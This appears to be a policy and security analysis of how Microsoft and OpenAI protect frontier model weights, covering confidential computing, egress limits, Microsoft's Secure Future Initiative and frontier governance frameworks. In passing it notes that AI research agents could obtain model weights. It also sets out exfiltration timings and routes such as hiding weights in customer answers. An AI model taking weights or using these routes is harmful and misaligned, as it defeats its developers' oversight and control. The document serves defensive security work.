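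RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, on conditions that are hard to meet. The hardware should resist physical attack, which the GPU versions available in 2024 did not. The protected area should run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Attestation proves which software is running but not that it has no flaws, so a bug in the serving program could still expose the weights from inside the protected area. Microsoft's research talk also lists continuing research on side channels, which leak information indirectly, for instance through the time an operation takes.

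RAND also wants each weight key to exist only inside the protected area that generated it. That suits a single machine better than a fleet, where thousands of servers need the key to the same model. In Azure's sequence the key store distributes the key, so the security of the weights depends on who can edit the release policy and who can approve new software. Microsoft's partial answer to the risk from software approvals, presented by Russinovich, is a permanent ledger of the code it signs, which lets outsiders audit what ran. The ledger could deter a dishonest release and help investigators afterwards, but the weights might already have been stolen by then.

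Another problem is that one company can fill most of the roles. If OpenAI relied on Azure for the machine, the attestation service and the key store, Microsoft would supply both the protection for the weights and the check that determines when to unlock them. OpenAI could reduce that dependence by keeping its keys with someone else. Confidential computing would protect Microsoft's own MAI models from a dishonest employee or a hacked account within the company. It would not protect them from Microsoft itself, but it doesn't need to, because Microsoft owns them.

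The scheme still requires trusting the chips' makers, because anyone who could tamper with their designs, firmware or signing secrets might defeat it. RAND wants developers to audit the source code behind all hardware at SL4, and it called network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. It also doubted that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because such software depends on so many other programs.

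### Why serving is harder than storing

An archive copy of a model is comparatively easy to guard because its owner can encrypt the file, divide the key among several executives, disconnect the storage and treat any attempt to open it as an emergency. None of these measures is possible for a model in service. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI said in 2024 that models have to be reachable online to be useful, and that this exposes them to attack.

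Scale also makes the weights harder to protect. Machines fail, restart and move between tasks all day, and each restart loads the weights again. Two people can't approve every load, so software releases the keys automatically, and people approve the policy and the code instead. RAND would still require several people, including a senior executive, to approve a fixed number of copies whenever a company sets up a new data centre. But a large fleet routinely moves terabytes of weights, so a large transfer doesn't stand out as it would from an archive.

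Using more data centres also puts more people near the machines. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), argued that Claude's weights were in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, and that Anthropic was therefore breaking its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He inferred the Microsoft copies from Claude's appearance in Foundry, which isn't conclusive evidence. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere.

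Commenters under the post then discussed what counts as "access". Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorised access to weights. Habryka thought the relevant group was everyone who could physically reach the machines or log in to them, which he estimated at 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines without permission to see the weights would find it quite difficult to extract them. He is probably right about log-ins if the server has well-implemented confidential computing. Otherwise, the difficulty depends on how well the cloud company limits its administrators, so Habryka's larger number is safer to plan for.

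RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for machines that no other organisation uses and a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. At SL4, the weights need at least a separate room, without phones or laptops, that neither one person nor two together can enter without further approval. RAND suspected that a cloud company's standard service couldn't meet the SL4 rules for storing weights, though a more "boutique" one might. Microsoft could provide SL4 storage for its own models more easily than a tenant could buy it, but it would need such rooms in every region where it sells local processing.

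Fine-tuning creates more files to protect. Sometimes the result is a complete new copy of the model, nearly as valuable as the original. Often it is an *adapter*, a small set of adjustments that is of little use without the base model but may reveal something about the customer's data. The tuning service could also leak the weights. RAND warns that a user who is allowed to choose any *loss function*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, could use it to extract them. A provider can avoid this by letting customers only supply examples and choose from a few fixed settings, which gives them less flexibility.

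### How long would a terabyte take to leave?

Limits on outgoing traffic, often called egress limits, can slow the theft of weights even after other defences have failed. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of MAI-Thinking-1, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter took up one byte. Sending the file out would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

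This assumes that the thief needs the whole file and has uninterrupted use of the full connection, with no other traffic. The first assumption makes the defender look safer than it is. RAND points out that models still work fairly well when stored at 4 bits per parameter, which halves the example file to 500 gigabytes. With a mixture of experts, perhaps a quarter of the file might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file.

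| Speed of the connection | Whole file (1 TB) | 4-bit version (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 93 days |

Only the last row gives the defender months to notice under the cautious assumption, and a service with many users can't run on 100 kilobits per second. As an invented example, if one rack of chips produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users and each token takes four bytes, ordinary answers use 320 kilobits per second. That is about 1.3 terabytes a year, more than the size of the model. RAND's example of a limit for SL4 is 5% of the weights' size per year. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 400 tokens a second, enough to serve eight people at once at 50 tokens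 a second each.

A cap on the whole service would be much looser. A thousand such racks would send out 320 megabits per second of legitimate answers, and any limit that allowed this would also let out a terabyte in about seven hours. Capping each rack is better. At one rack's rate, a thief would need about 290 days to take the full file, or 29 days for the useful tenth, and would have to crowd out all of the rack's legitimate traffic. Images, audio, logs and software maintenance also add outgoing data, so a real cap would have to be looser or treat each kind of traffic separately.

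RAND's looser suggestion for researchers has a similar problem. It proposes a yearly limit of under 1% of the weights' size, and gives the example of a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the example model. A single corrupt researcher would need 83 years to take out the whole file, so the quota protects well against one person but poorly against an attacker who controls most of the accounts.

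A cap on data transfer slows theft, but the defender has to use the extra time to find the intruder. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a patient state could in principle steal the weights slowly. But a model that takes two years to steal will be well behind the frontier by the time the theft is complete, which makes slow theft much less attractive than quick theft.

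Anthropic has been the most explicit developer about limiting how much data can leave its systems. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls that look for unusual bandwidth use and block suspicious traffic, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. Anthropic aimed these measures mainly at non-state attackers, and expected limits tight enough to make undetected theft very difficult to come only later. OpenAI's published control, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, allows network traffic only to destinations approved in advance. This blocks transfers to unknown servers but doesn't by itself limit how much data can go to an approved one, so the two controls would work well together.

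### What Microsoft uses and what it sells

Microsoft has announced most of these defences as products for its customers. Its *How Azure is ensuring the future of GPUs is confidential* lists model weights among the things the product can keep from unauthorised parties. But offering a defence to customers doesn't mean Microsoft applies it to GPT-6.2 Astra or MAI-Thinking-1.

| Defence | What Microsoft offers customers | What Microsoft or OpenAI has described for its own models |
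|---|---|---|
| Hardware key protection | Azure Integrated HSM, alongside central key services | The HSM is in every new Azure server, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention weights |
| Confidential computing on GPUs | Virtual machines with Nvidia H100 chips | A service for OpenAI's Whisper, apparently still in preview in 2026 |
| Attestation before key release | A feature of Azure's key store | Microsoft shows it as the general pattern, without applying it to a frontier model |
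| Limits on outgoing traffic | Virtual Data Diode, which Russinovich presents but doesn't list among the released products | OpenAI's approved destinations, described in 2024 for unreleased weights |

The Virtual Data Diode is the most relevant new idea in the table. Russinovich describes it as a way to stop data from leaving even if an attacker has compromised the service. The hypervisor enforces rules about which networks the service may reach, and attestation covers both the rules and the hypervisor. As he presents it, the diode controls where data may go, so it looks closer to OpenAI's list of destinations than to a cap on volume.

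Whisper, a speech-to-text model, is the only OpenAI model that Microsoft names as running under confidential computing. OpenAI's head of security, quoted in Microsoft's *General Availability*, said his company had helped "validate and test" it. But OpenAI published Whisper's weights in 2022, so they are not secret. The service protects customers' recordings, and Microsoft describes it in terms of privacy and encrypted prompts. It shows that the method works for a small model but gives no evidence that GPT weights have the same protection.

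Microsoft uses confidential computing to protect other valuable secrets. Russinovich's examples include the company's payment service, its software licensing and the service that signs log-in tokens, which he says runs on it entirely. Frontier models are harder to protect this way. An H100 has at most 94 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least eleven of them, and the protection has to cover the links between them as well. Microsoft may have started with Whisper because it fits on a single chip. Newer hardware may already have removed the obstacle, but Microsoft hasn't announced confidential computing for the weights that a state would most want to steal.

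## Does the Secure Future Initiative cover AI models and their weights?

The Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide security reform, is Microsoft's main response to the state attackers who broke into it in 2023. Microsoft applies it to "all Microsoft tenants and production environments", which must include the machines that serve GPT-6.2 Astra to customers. But weights need some protections that ordinary business systems don't, and a general reform may not provide them.

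### How the initiative works

Microsoft launched SFI in November 2023, after a China-based group broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, to reach US government emails, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. For about the first year, Microsoft concentrated on training staff and moving engineers to security work. By April 2025 it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. AI was part of SFI from the start, but as a tool for defenders. ITPro's *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative puts AI at the heart of its security* reports that Microsoft promised at the launch to bring AI-powered tools into its own security work.

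The work falls under six engineering pillars:

- **Identities and secrets:** letting in only verified people and programs, and guarding the keys that prove who they are
- **Tenants and isolation:** keeping Microsoft's many tenants and systems apart, so that a break-in at one doesn't open the others
- **Networks:** dividing networks into small segments and controlling the traffic between them
- **Engineering systems:** protecting source code and the automated *pipelines* that turn it into running software
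- **Monitoring and detection:** collecting logs and looking for suspicious behaviour
- **Response and remediation:** fixing flaws and containing intrusions quickly

Each pillar has several objectives. Microsoft's reports count 28 in all, though its public list has 29 entries. The table compares the progress Microsoft reported in April 2025 with the counts in its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

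| Report | At target | Nearing completion | Significant progress | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None reported | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| November 2025 | None reported | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

Over those 15 months, the number of objectives at or near their target rose from five to six. These counts are a poor measure of speed, because Microsoft changes its objectives as threats change and sometimes widens their scope. For instance, it reported a 72% success rate in its work to fix severe cloud flaws faster, after bringing more flaws into the programme. Microsoft also sets the targets, measures its progress and decides when it has met them. Its summaries of the last two reports mention no outside audit of the results.

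### What the July figures measure

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the July report, gives several figures on obstacles that a thief of model weights would face.

Phishing-resistant multi-factor log-in now protects 99.97% of "user/device pairs" at Microsoft. With it, an employee fooled by a fake website can't give away a password or code that would work on the real one. In November 2025 Microsoft put the figure at 99.6%. If both figures count the same thing, the exceptions fell from 40 in every 10,000 pairs to three. The figure leaves out software, which signs in with its own keys and certificates. This kind of log-in also doesn't stop attackers who bypass it. The group that stole a Microsoft signing key in 2023 could make its own tokens, so better log-ins for employees would not have kept it out.

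Cross-boundary credential isolation reached 98.7%. A credential crosses a boundary if someone who finds it in one tenant, environment or cloud can use it to get into another. For example, an attacker might take over a neglected test system, find a key there, and use it to enter a system that serves customers. Microsoft has been removing these credentials, and the figure rose from about 94% in April 2025 to about 98% that November. It doesn't cover an attacker's movements within a single tenant, so it can't be used to judge what an intruder could do after reaching the tenant that holds the weights.

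A percentage like this also counts every credential equally. Suppose, to use an invented number, that 50 credentials could each lead to a model's weights, and that each independently has the average 98.7% chance of being isolated. The chance that all 50 are isolated is then 0.987^50, or about 52%. The average doesn't show whether Microsoft dealt with the most dangerous credentials first, in which case the real chance would be much better, or left the hardest cases until last. Old, important systems are often the hardest to change.

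Engineering defaults now prevent 83% of pipelines from fetching software packages from unapproved sources. This matters for weights because the program that serves a model holds them decrypted in memory and usually depends on many packages written by outsiders. A single malicious package could send the weights to an attacker. It is unclear whether the 83% includes the pipelines that build Microsoft's model-serving software, and an attacker can also slip malicious code into an approved package. In November 2025, Microsoft said that similar work to block direct access to public package collections was about 89% complete. The July figure of 83% may be lower because Microsoft counted differently or widened the scope, rather than because protection declined.

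Microsoft also revoked public access to more than 732,000 resources, a category that includes storage accounts and databases. This may be the most useful of the July figures for a stored weights file, because an outsider with a stolen key can't open storage that isn't reachable from the internet. The figure for wider network isolation is harder to interpret. In July Microsoft was extending isolation across a million resources, but its post doesn't separate those in "enforced" mode from those in "learning" mode, which shows what the new rules would do before they start blocking traffic. In November about 500,000 resources were in enforced mode and over 1.1 million were in learning mode.

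### How the reform treats AI

In the July summary, Microsoft mainly discusses AI as a tool for finding security flaws. Attackers use frontier models to find flaws and chain them together, and defenders can use AI to find the same flaws first. The measure in the summary that comes closest to protecting models is the Azure Integrated HSM, a chip that Microsoft says strengthens trust in hardware "for cloud and AI workloads". It protects the key to an encrypted weights file, but not the weights once they are decrypted.

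The rest concerns the safe use of AI. Microsoft offers companies ways to manage their AI agents' accounts. Its SFI guidance for customers, which Microsoft updates between reports, has new entries on monitoring AI systems, responding to incidents in them, and defending them against *prompt injection*, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Following all of this guidance would better protect a customer against a misbehaving agent, but it isn't aimed at stopping someone from copying the model.

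Neither the July summary nor the blog post mentions weights, training clusters, the MAI models or OpenAI. Both condense a longer report, so the omission doesn't prove that SFI has no goal covering them. Microsoft's public list of objectives, with progress as of November 2025, is better evidence. None of its 29 objectives mentions model weights, although some are quite specific, such as the one for the format and storage of security logs.

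Microsoft recognises the danger in *From capability to responsibility* (May 2026), which calls AI systems "high‑value targets, requiring stronger protection of models, systems, data, and underlying infrastructure". It also makes five recommendations to governments and industry, on basic security practice, the careful release of powerful models, managing vulnerabilities, fixing them faster, and international cooperation. The last includes securing AI systems, but gives no measure for weights and no date. In the same post, Microsoft says SFI has strengthened its foundations "for this age of AI", partly by using AI to find and fix flaws.

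### The April 2026 promise to OpenAI

Microsoft came closer to a specific promise in a joint announcement with OpenAI on 23 April 2026, which Telecom Live's *OpenAI, Microsoft expand cybersecurity partnership amid rising AI threats* (2026) traces to a post on X. OpenAI agreed to give Microsoft its most capable cyber models through Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme gives defenders more access as they earn OpenAI's trust, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). In return, Microsoft would help protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure, and the two companies' shared customers.

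Accounts differ on how much help this involves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* says Microsoft put its "entire cybersecurity team" behind the work. Windows Report's *Microsoft and OpenAI Expand Partnership to Boost AI Cybersecurity* says Microsoft is using its security teams to help, and that details were limited. The second account is more plausible, since the same people also have to protect Windows, Azure and Microsoft's other customers.

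A promise to protect "models" would ordinarily include their weights, but neither account includes a security level, a deadline, a limit on access or a duty to report a theft. An outsider couldn't check a year later whether Microsoft had kept its side, short of hearing that someone had stolen a model. OpenAI's side is easier to check, because Microsoft either gets the cyber models or doesn't. When Microsoft described the partnership eight days later, it mentioned the access programme and support for OpenAI's early test deployments, but not the protection of OpenAI's systems.

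In the announcement, the companies cited SFI as existing work that the partnership builds on to make the wider software ecosystem safer, including open-source software. That mention does not extend SFI's scope, and Microsoft has not since published a new objective for OpenAI's weights.

Four days later, the revised licence terms freed OpenAI to use any cloud. Microsoft's analysts can warn OpenAI about a threat to its systems at Amazon or Oracle, but they can't set the access rules there. The warnings could still be valuable, because Microsoft follows state groups such as Storm-0940 closely, and a developer that learns early how such a group gets in has time to fix the weakness.

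### What a weights file inherits

SFI could protect model weights well without mentioning them. Weights are files stored in a cloud and accessed through accounts, so rules for files, clouds and accounts also apply to them.

An attacker who wanted to copy MAI-Thinking-1 from Azure might start by phishing an engineer, but the new log-ins would defeat most attempts. Even with a working account, the attacker would need one of the locked-down computers that Microsoft requires for all access to its production systems. Moving from an office system to the one that holds the model might require a credential that works on both, and few of those remain. Reading the file would require an account with permission, and Microsoft's programme to cut excess permissions was 78% complete in November 2025. The transfer might then hit a network barrier or trigger one of more than 350 automated detections, some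 of which target exfiltration.

An attacker has to get past all of these, so small improvements to each add up. If five barriers each let through one attempt in five, and they fail independently, about one attempt in 3,000 gets past them all. Microsoft reasons similarly when it blames the worst breaches on several gaps that an attacker can link together. The assumption of independence is weak, because several barriers rely on the same identity system. An attacker who can forge a token may get past the log-in, device check and permission check together.

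Unlike special rules for weights, a company-wide reform also protects copies that nobody remembered to list. RAND's warning about extra, less secure copies applies to a forgotten checkpoint in a test system as much as to a copy in another company's cloud. By November 2025 Microsoft was centrally tracking more than 98% of its production infrastructure, and by July 2026 it had shut down 1.4 million unused apps. Work like this makes it less likely that a stray copy remains on a system with an old password.

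How much SFI protects a copy of a model's weights depends on who runs the system that holds it. OpenAI's models in Microsoft Foundry and the MAI models that Microsoft serves should get nearly all of SFI's protections, since Microsoft runs the machines, accounts and storage. When OpenAI rents Azure machines for its own research, it benefits from a better-protected platform, but it manages its own staff accounts and decides who may read its files. The same would be true of customers using MAI Licensed Weights if they can reach the file. Such customers still get some of SFI's benefits by default, such as the multi-factor log-in that Microsoft made mandatory for all Azure users. SFI does not protect copies at other clouds and outside hosts.

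The inheritance argument is less certain for Microsoft's own training clusters. The reform's scope includes all of Microsoft's tenants, but many of the published figures, including those for infrastructure tracking and locked-down computers, are for production systems, which usually means the live systems customers depend on. A cluster training an unreleased model may not count as one. Its researchers also want freedom to run new code and move large files, which these controls restrict. Microsoft hasn't published whether it treats training clusters as production. If it does, the argument also applies to its most valuable unreleased models.

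An attacker could record encrypted traffic between data centres now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Microsoft aims to move its critical products by 2029 to encryption that would withstand this, which would also help protect weights in transit. The danger to weights shrinks with time, because a model decrypted in the 2030s will be long out of date. It would become more serious if AI systems soon found ways to break today's encryption, a risk the NSA raised in December 2026.

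### What general controls leave out

SFI's principle of *least privilege* is that people should have only the access their work requires, but someone still has to decide how many people's work requires reading the weights. RAND's benchmarks give numbers, such as 20 people allowed to make new copies. Without a number, access can grow through requests that each seem reasonable. A researcher with a proper role, a secure log-in and a locked-down computer passes every check that the attacker above had to defeat, and may then be able to copy the file. The researcher could be taking bribes, or an attacker could be controlling the researcher's computer.

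Microsoft requires a minimum number of approvers for changes to its source code, and nearly all changes to its production code include a check that a person is physically present. It could apply both controls to reading a weights file, but no published SFI objective requires this.

The Secure Future Initiative's principles on network traffic are stronger than its published measures. Its network pillar aims to "isolate high-value assets and enforce strict egress control", and a frontier model is among Microsoft's most valuable assets. But the network measures Microsoft reports control which systems may connect to each other, and none limits the volume of traffic. An intruder could send weights out within these rules by taking over an approved destination or hiding pieces of the weights in answers to customers. The exfiltration detections might stop this if someone acts on the alarm in time.

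Microsoft could also test its defences by trying to steal its own weights. Its nearest published equivalent is a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's source code, log-in settings, network layout and live behaviour together, looking for weaknesses that only appear in combination. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of what the system found, but that figure doesn't show how many weaknesses it missed. A test aimed at weights would be narrower and harsher. Microsoft could give a skilled team several months and an ordinary employee's access, put a dummy file the same size as the weights in a serving cluster, and record how much of it the team got out before anyone noticed. Outsiders would learn more about the safety of GPT-6.2 Astra from the result than from any of the July percentages.

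Investigators would also need good records after a theft, and the general controls only partly provide them. Microsoft aims to keep security logs for at least two years. In November 2025, about 72% of its services recorded them in the standard form. RAND observes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, which suggests that two years may be too short for the most serious attacks.

SFI's first objective names a specific asset, signing keys, and the kind of protection it needs. A secret of this kind was behind the 2023 break-in, and in April 2024 a US government review board criticised Microsoft for not replacing an important class of these keys automatically. TechTarget reports that Microsoft has changed how its systems generate, store and rotate them. Microsoft also reports that by November 2025 it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign log-in tokens for Entra ID, its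 identity service, to confidential computing. A similar objective for weights could report the share of frontier-model servers that run under confidential computing and the number of people who can read the files.

The Secure Future Initiative covers the Microsoft systems around the weights but, on the published evidence, has no objective for the weights themselves. Microsoft makes its public promises about weights separately, in its Frontier Governance Framework. It may also have unpublished internal rules for weights, and it would have fair reasons to keep some details from attackers. Securing the surrounding systems is valuable protection against criminals and against state groups that try thousands of targets and take the easy ones. But it doesn't show that Microsoft could stop a state that had picked out one model and was willing to spend years getting it.

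## What protection has Microsoft promised for its most dangerous models, and who checks it?

Microsoft's promises about model weights are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy separate from the Secure Future Initiative. The framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024 with the support of several governments. Microsoft published the first version in February 2025 and the current one in February 2026. It has promised to discuss improvements at least every twelve months and to publish any material change within 30 days.

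### How Microsoft rates a model

Microsoft first screens each model covered by the framework. It measures the model's general abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and planning, on benchmarks hard enough that the best models typically score below 70%. It repeats the test at several points in training, before release, and at least every six months after that.

If the model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft assesses it in more depth and rates it Low, Medium, High or Critical on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to do expert work unsupervised. The 2026 version added two more, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation, but Microsoft is still working out how to test for them.

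A model is rated High for cyberattacks if it gives someone of low to medium skill real help with highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding new zero-days. One way for a model to be rated Critical is to enable a "well-resourced and expert actor" to carry out novel, effective attacks on hardened targets. State hacking groups fit that description well, so a state would have good reason to steal such a model.

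The security a model gets depends on its score before Microsoft adds any safety measures. To get that score, testers try to bring out everything the model can do, including by fine-tuning it and connecting it to tools. This is the right score to use because a thief with the weights can do the same.

Microsoft bases its decision to release the model on a later score, given after it has added safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. That score must come down to Low or Medium. A model could pass because it refuses reliably, but a thief could train the refusals out of a stolen copy. So a Medium score at release doesn't tell us much about how bad a theft would be.

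### What High and Critical models would get

Models rated High get security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". That closely matches RAND's SL3, the level for criminal syndicates and insiders. Microsoft gives examples of what it requires:

- Access to the weights of the most capable models only for core research and for safety and security teams
- Several layers of security controls, in case some fail, and encrypted weights
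- Advanced "red teaming", in which testers play the part of attackers trying to steal the weights, with outside testers "where appropriate"

This goes further than the Secure Future Initiative's published objectives in limiting who may read weights and in testing for theft. But Microsoft doesn't state a maximum number of people with access or promise to publish the red-teaming results.

For Critical models, Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" but doesn't define that level. It writes that security practices need further work and investment before they can protect such models, and that the requirements "will likely include" hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with detailed logging, and a physical limit on bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world. The bandwidth limit is one of RAND's measures for SL4. Microsoft doesn't mention RAND's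 other main SL4 measures here, such as confidential computing and a delay before code changes take effect, or say which attackers the safeguards should stop.

Elsewhere in the framework, Microsoft calls RAND's security levels "a benchmark to guide robustness requirements" for unreleased model weights and critical infrastructure, but it doesn't commit to reaching any of the levels. "Unreleased" could mean weights that Microsoft hasn't published, which would include those of every model it sells as a service, or only the weights of models that aren't yet on sale. The first meaning is more likely, since AI companies and regulators normally use the word that way.

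Microsoft has not promised to withstand a state attacker. Its promise for High models is a level below RAND's SL4, which covers a state group's ordinary operations. For Critical models, it has published only a list of measures it "will likely include", which is too tentative for outsiders to hold it to. Microsoft's admission that the methods for protecting Critical models aren't ready is fair, since RAND thought the same about SL5 in 2024.

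Microsoft makes one firm promise that might fill the gap. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. It repeated this in its self-report to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme in which AI developers describe their safety practices. If Microsoft counts theft by a state as such a risk, it would have to pause development of a Critical model until its security could prevent that theft. The text allows that reading but doesn't require it. The promise appears among the safety measures, in a passage about rating a model's abilities again after mitigation, and not in the part on security. The pause lasts until mitigation methods catch up with the risk, and Microsoft's framework doesn't specify how well protected the weights must be before work can resume.

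### Which models does the framework cover?

Microsoft runs the screening test on any model subject to frontier-model rules under laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. These laws identify such models mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's threshold is 10^26.

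Microsoft's own flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, may fall below California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active parameters, so it would take about 480 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold and about 48 trillion to reach the EU's, which is 10^25. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has a similar number of active parameters, on about 15 trillion. The later stages of training add to the total, possibly a lot, so MAI-Thinking-1 could be on either side of the EU's threshold. Microsoft describes its framework as covering its "most advanced" models, but it can also apply the framework to a smaller one.

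Microsoft claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash, a small, specialised model, beats GPT-6 Astra on a hacking benchmark. But the model might not meet the computation thresholds, and the screening test measures general abilities, so a model that was excellent at finding security flaws and mediocre at most other things could get through without a deeper assessment. Microsoft acknowledges this weakness in principle, since it intends to move towards screening for the dangerous abilities directly. It has also restricted the model to a small group of customers at first, which is one of the framework's safety measures, though a careful seller might do that without the framework.

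The framework covers another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computation that went into the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know the base model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching that threshold would take 1,000 chips about 96 days. Ordinary fine-tuning and removing a model's refusals each use a tiny fraction of that computation.

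The framework doesn't seem to cover OpenAI's models, even though their weights are probably the most valuable on Microsoft's machines. It has no clause on outside models that Microsoft only hosts. Microsoft describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development", and the security section is about "its models". According to the February change log, Microsoft also aligned the framework's scope with that of the frontier laws, which mostly put their duties on the model's developer. Read literally, the screening test might still cover hosted models such as GPT-6 Astra, because the frontier laws certainly apply to it.

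Microsoft has other policies that might apply to the models it hosts. It revised its Responsible AI Standard in 2026 to reflect its separate roles in models, platform services and applications, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Microsoft is a platform provider when it hosts OpenAI's models. Infobae's *Microsoft ajusta sus reglas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) lists measures such as threat modelling for AI agents, defences against prompt injection and monitoring after launch. Microsoft AI's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets out what MAI models should refuse to do and requires them to accept being shut down, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI had not yet trained any model on the code. These measures and the code concern how people use a model and how it behaves, so they offer little protection once someone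 has stolen it.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber risk, the first OpenAI model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. While working on an internal benchmark of 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found and used two zero-days.

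OpenAI defines Critical by whether the model can attack many hardened systems without human help, while Microsoft defines it by how much the model helps a person. Astra would almost certainly be Critical by Microsoft's definition too, since a well-funded expert with a tool that finds and links zero-days by itself could mount new attacks on hardened targets. If Microsoft's framework covered Astra, the company would have to give it the highest level of security, for which it has named only likely measures. If not, Microsoft's only published promise specific to OpenAI's models is its April 2026 promise to help protect them, which doesn't specify a security level.

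The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested what someone could do with such a model once its protections were off. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building and expected no 2026 model to break. GPT-6.2 Astra, without the cyber guardrails of the public version, succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. A setup error makes the result less impressive, because it gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI also pointed out that real attackers face the provider's safeguards and monitoring, and must avoid the target's security team. A state that had stolen the weights would only have to avoid the security team.

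### What OpenAI's own rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for such models. A model rated High needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard during development, and safeguards against misuse before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

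OpenAI developed Astra before, or very nearly before, it had safeguards for a Critical model. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and that it was tightening its controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also still rewriting its Preparedness Framework that month. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run under new security requirements. Four days later it declared Astra Critical, using the 2025 definition, and said its safeguards were sufficient for release.

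OpenAI wrote new requirements before it resumed the run, so in a sense it met its own condition. But the safeguards in *Path to Astra* cover misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. They include refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on who gets the advanced cyber abilities, none of which would do much against someone who had copied the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, comes closer to addressing theft. It mentions stricter isolation and "checkpoint encryption" for internal development and deployment, but doesn't specify which attackers these measures should stop or whether they extend to copies that Microsoft and other clouds run.

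GPT-6.2 Astra, which Microsoft has sold since November, has higher risk ratings than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it Critical for cyber and High for biological and chemical risk. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that is rated High for AI self-improvement, meaning it can substantially speed up AI research. OpenAI's 2025 rules require the High security standard for that ability, so weight security would matter for this model even without its cyber skills. The system card also raises the possibility that AI agents doing research could obtain model weights, so OpenAI now has to guard the weights against its own software as well as outsiders.

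The Preparedness Framework doesn't bind Microsoft directly, because it is OpenAI's internal policy. A group of OpenAI staff advises on safeguards, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI can extend the framework's duties to Microsoft only by contract, and the published summaries of their terms don't mention any such duties. OpenAI seems to think current rules for model hosts are too weak. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to make "inference providers", the companies that host and run models, secure the systems they control.

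### How Anthropic and Google compare

Anthropic's protections aim mainly at non-state attackers and are closest to Microsoft's promise for High models, though Anthropic has been more open about the limits of its protections. Microsoft's promise to pause is now stronger on paper than Anthropic's. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

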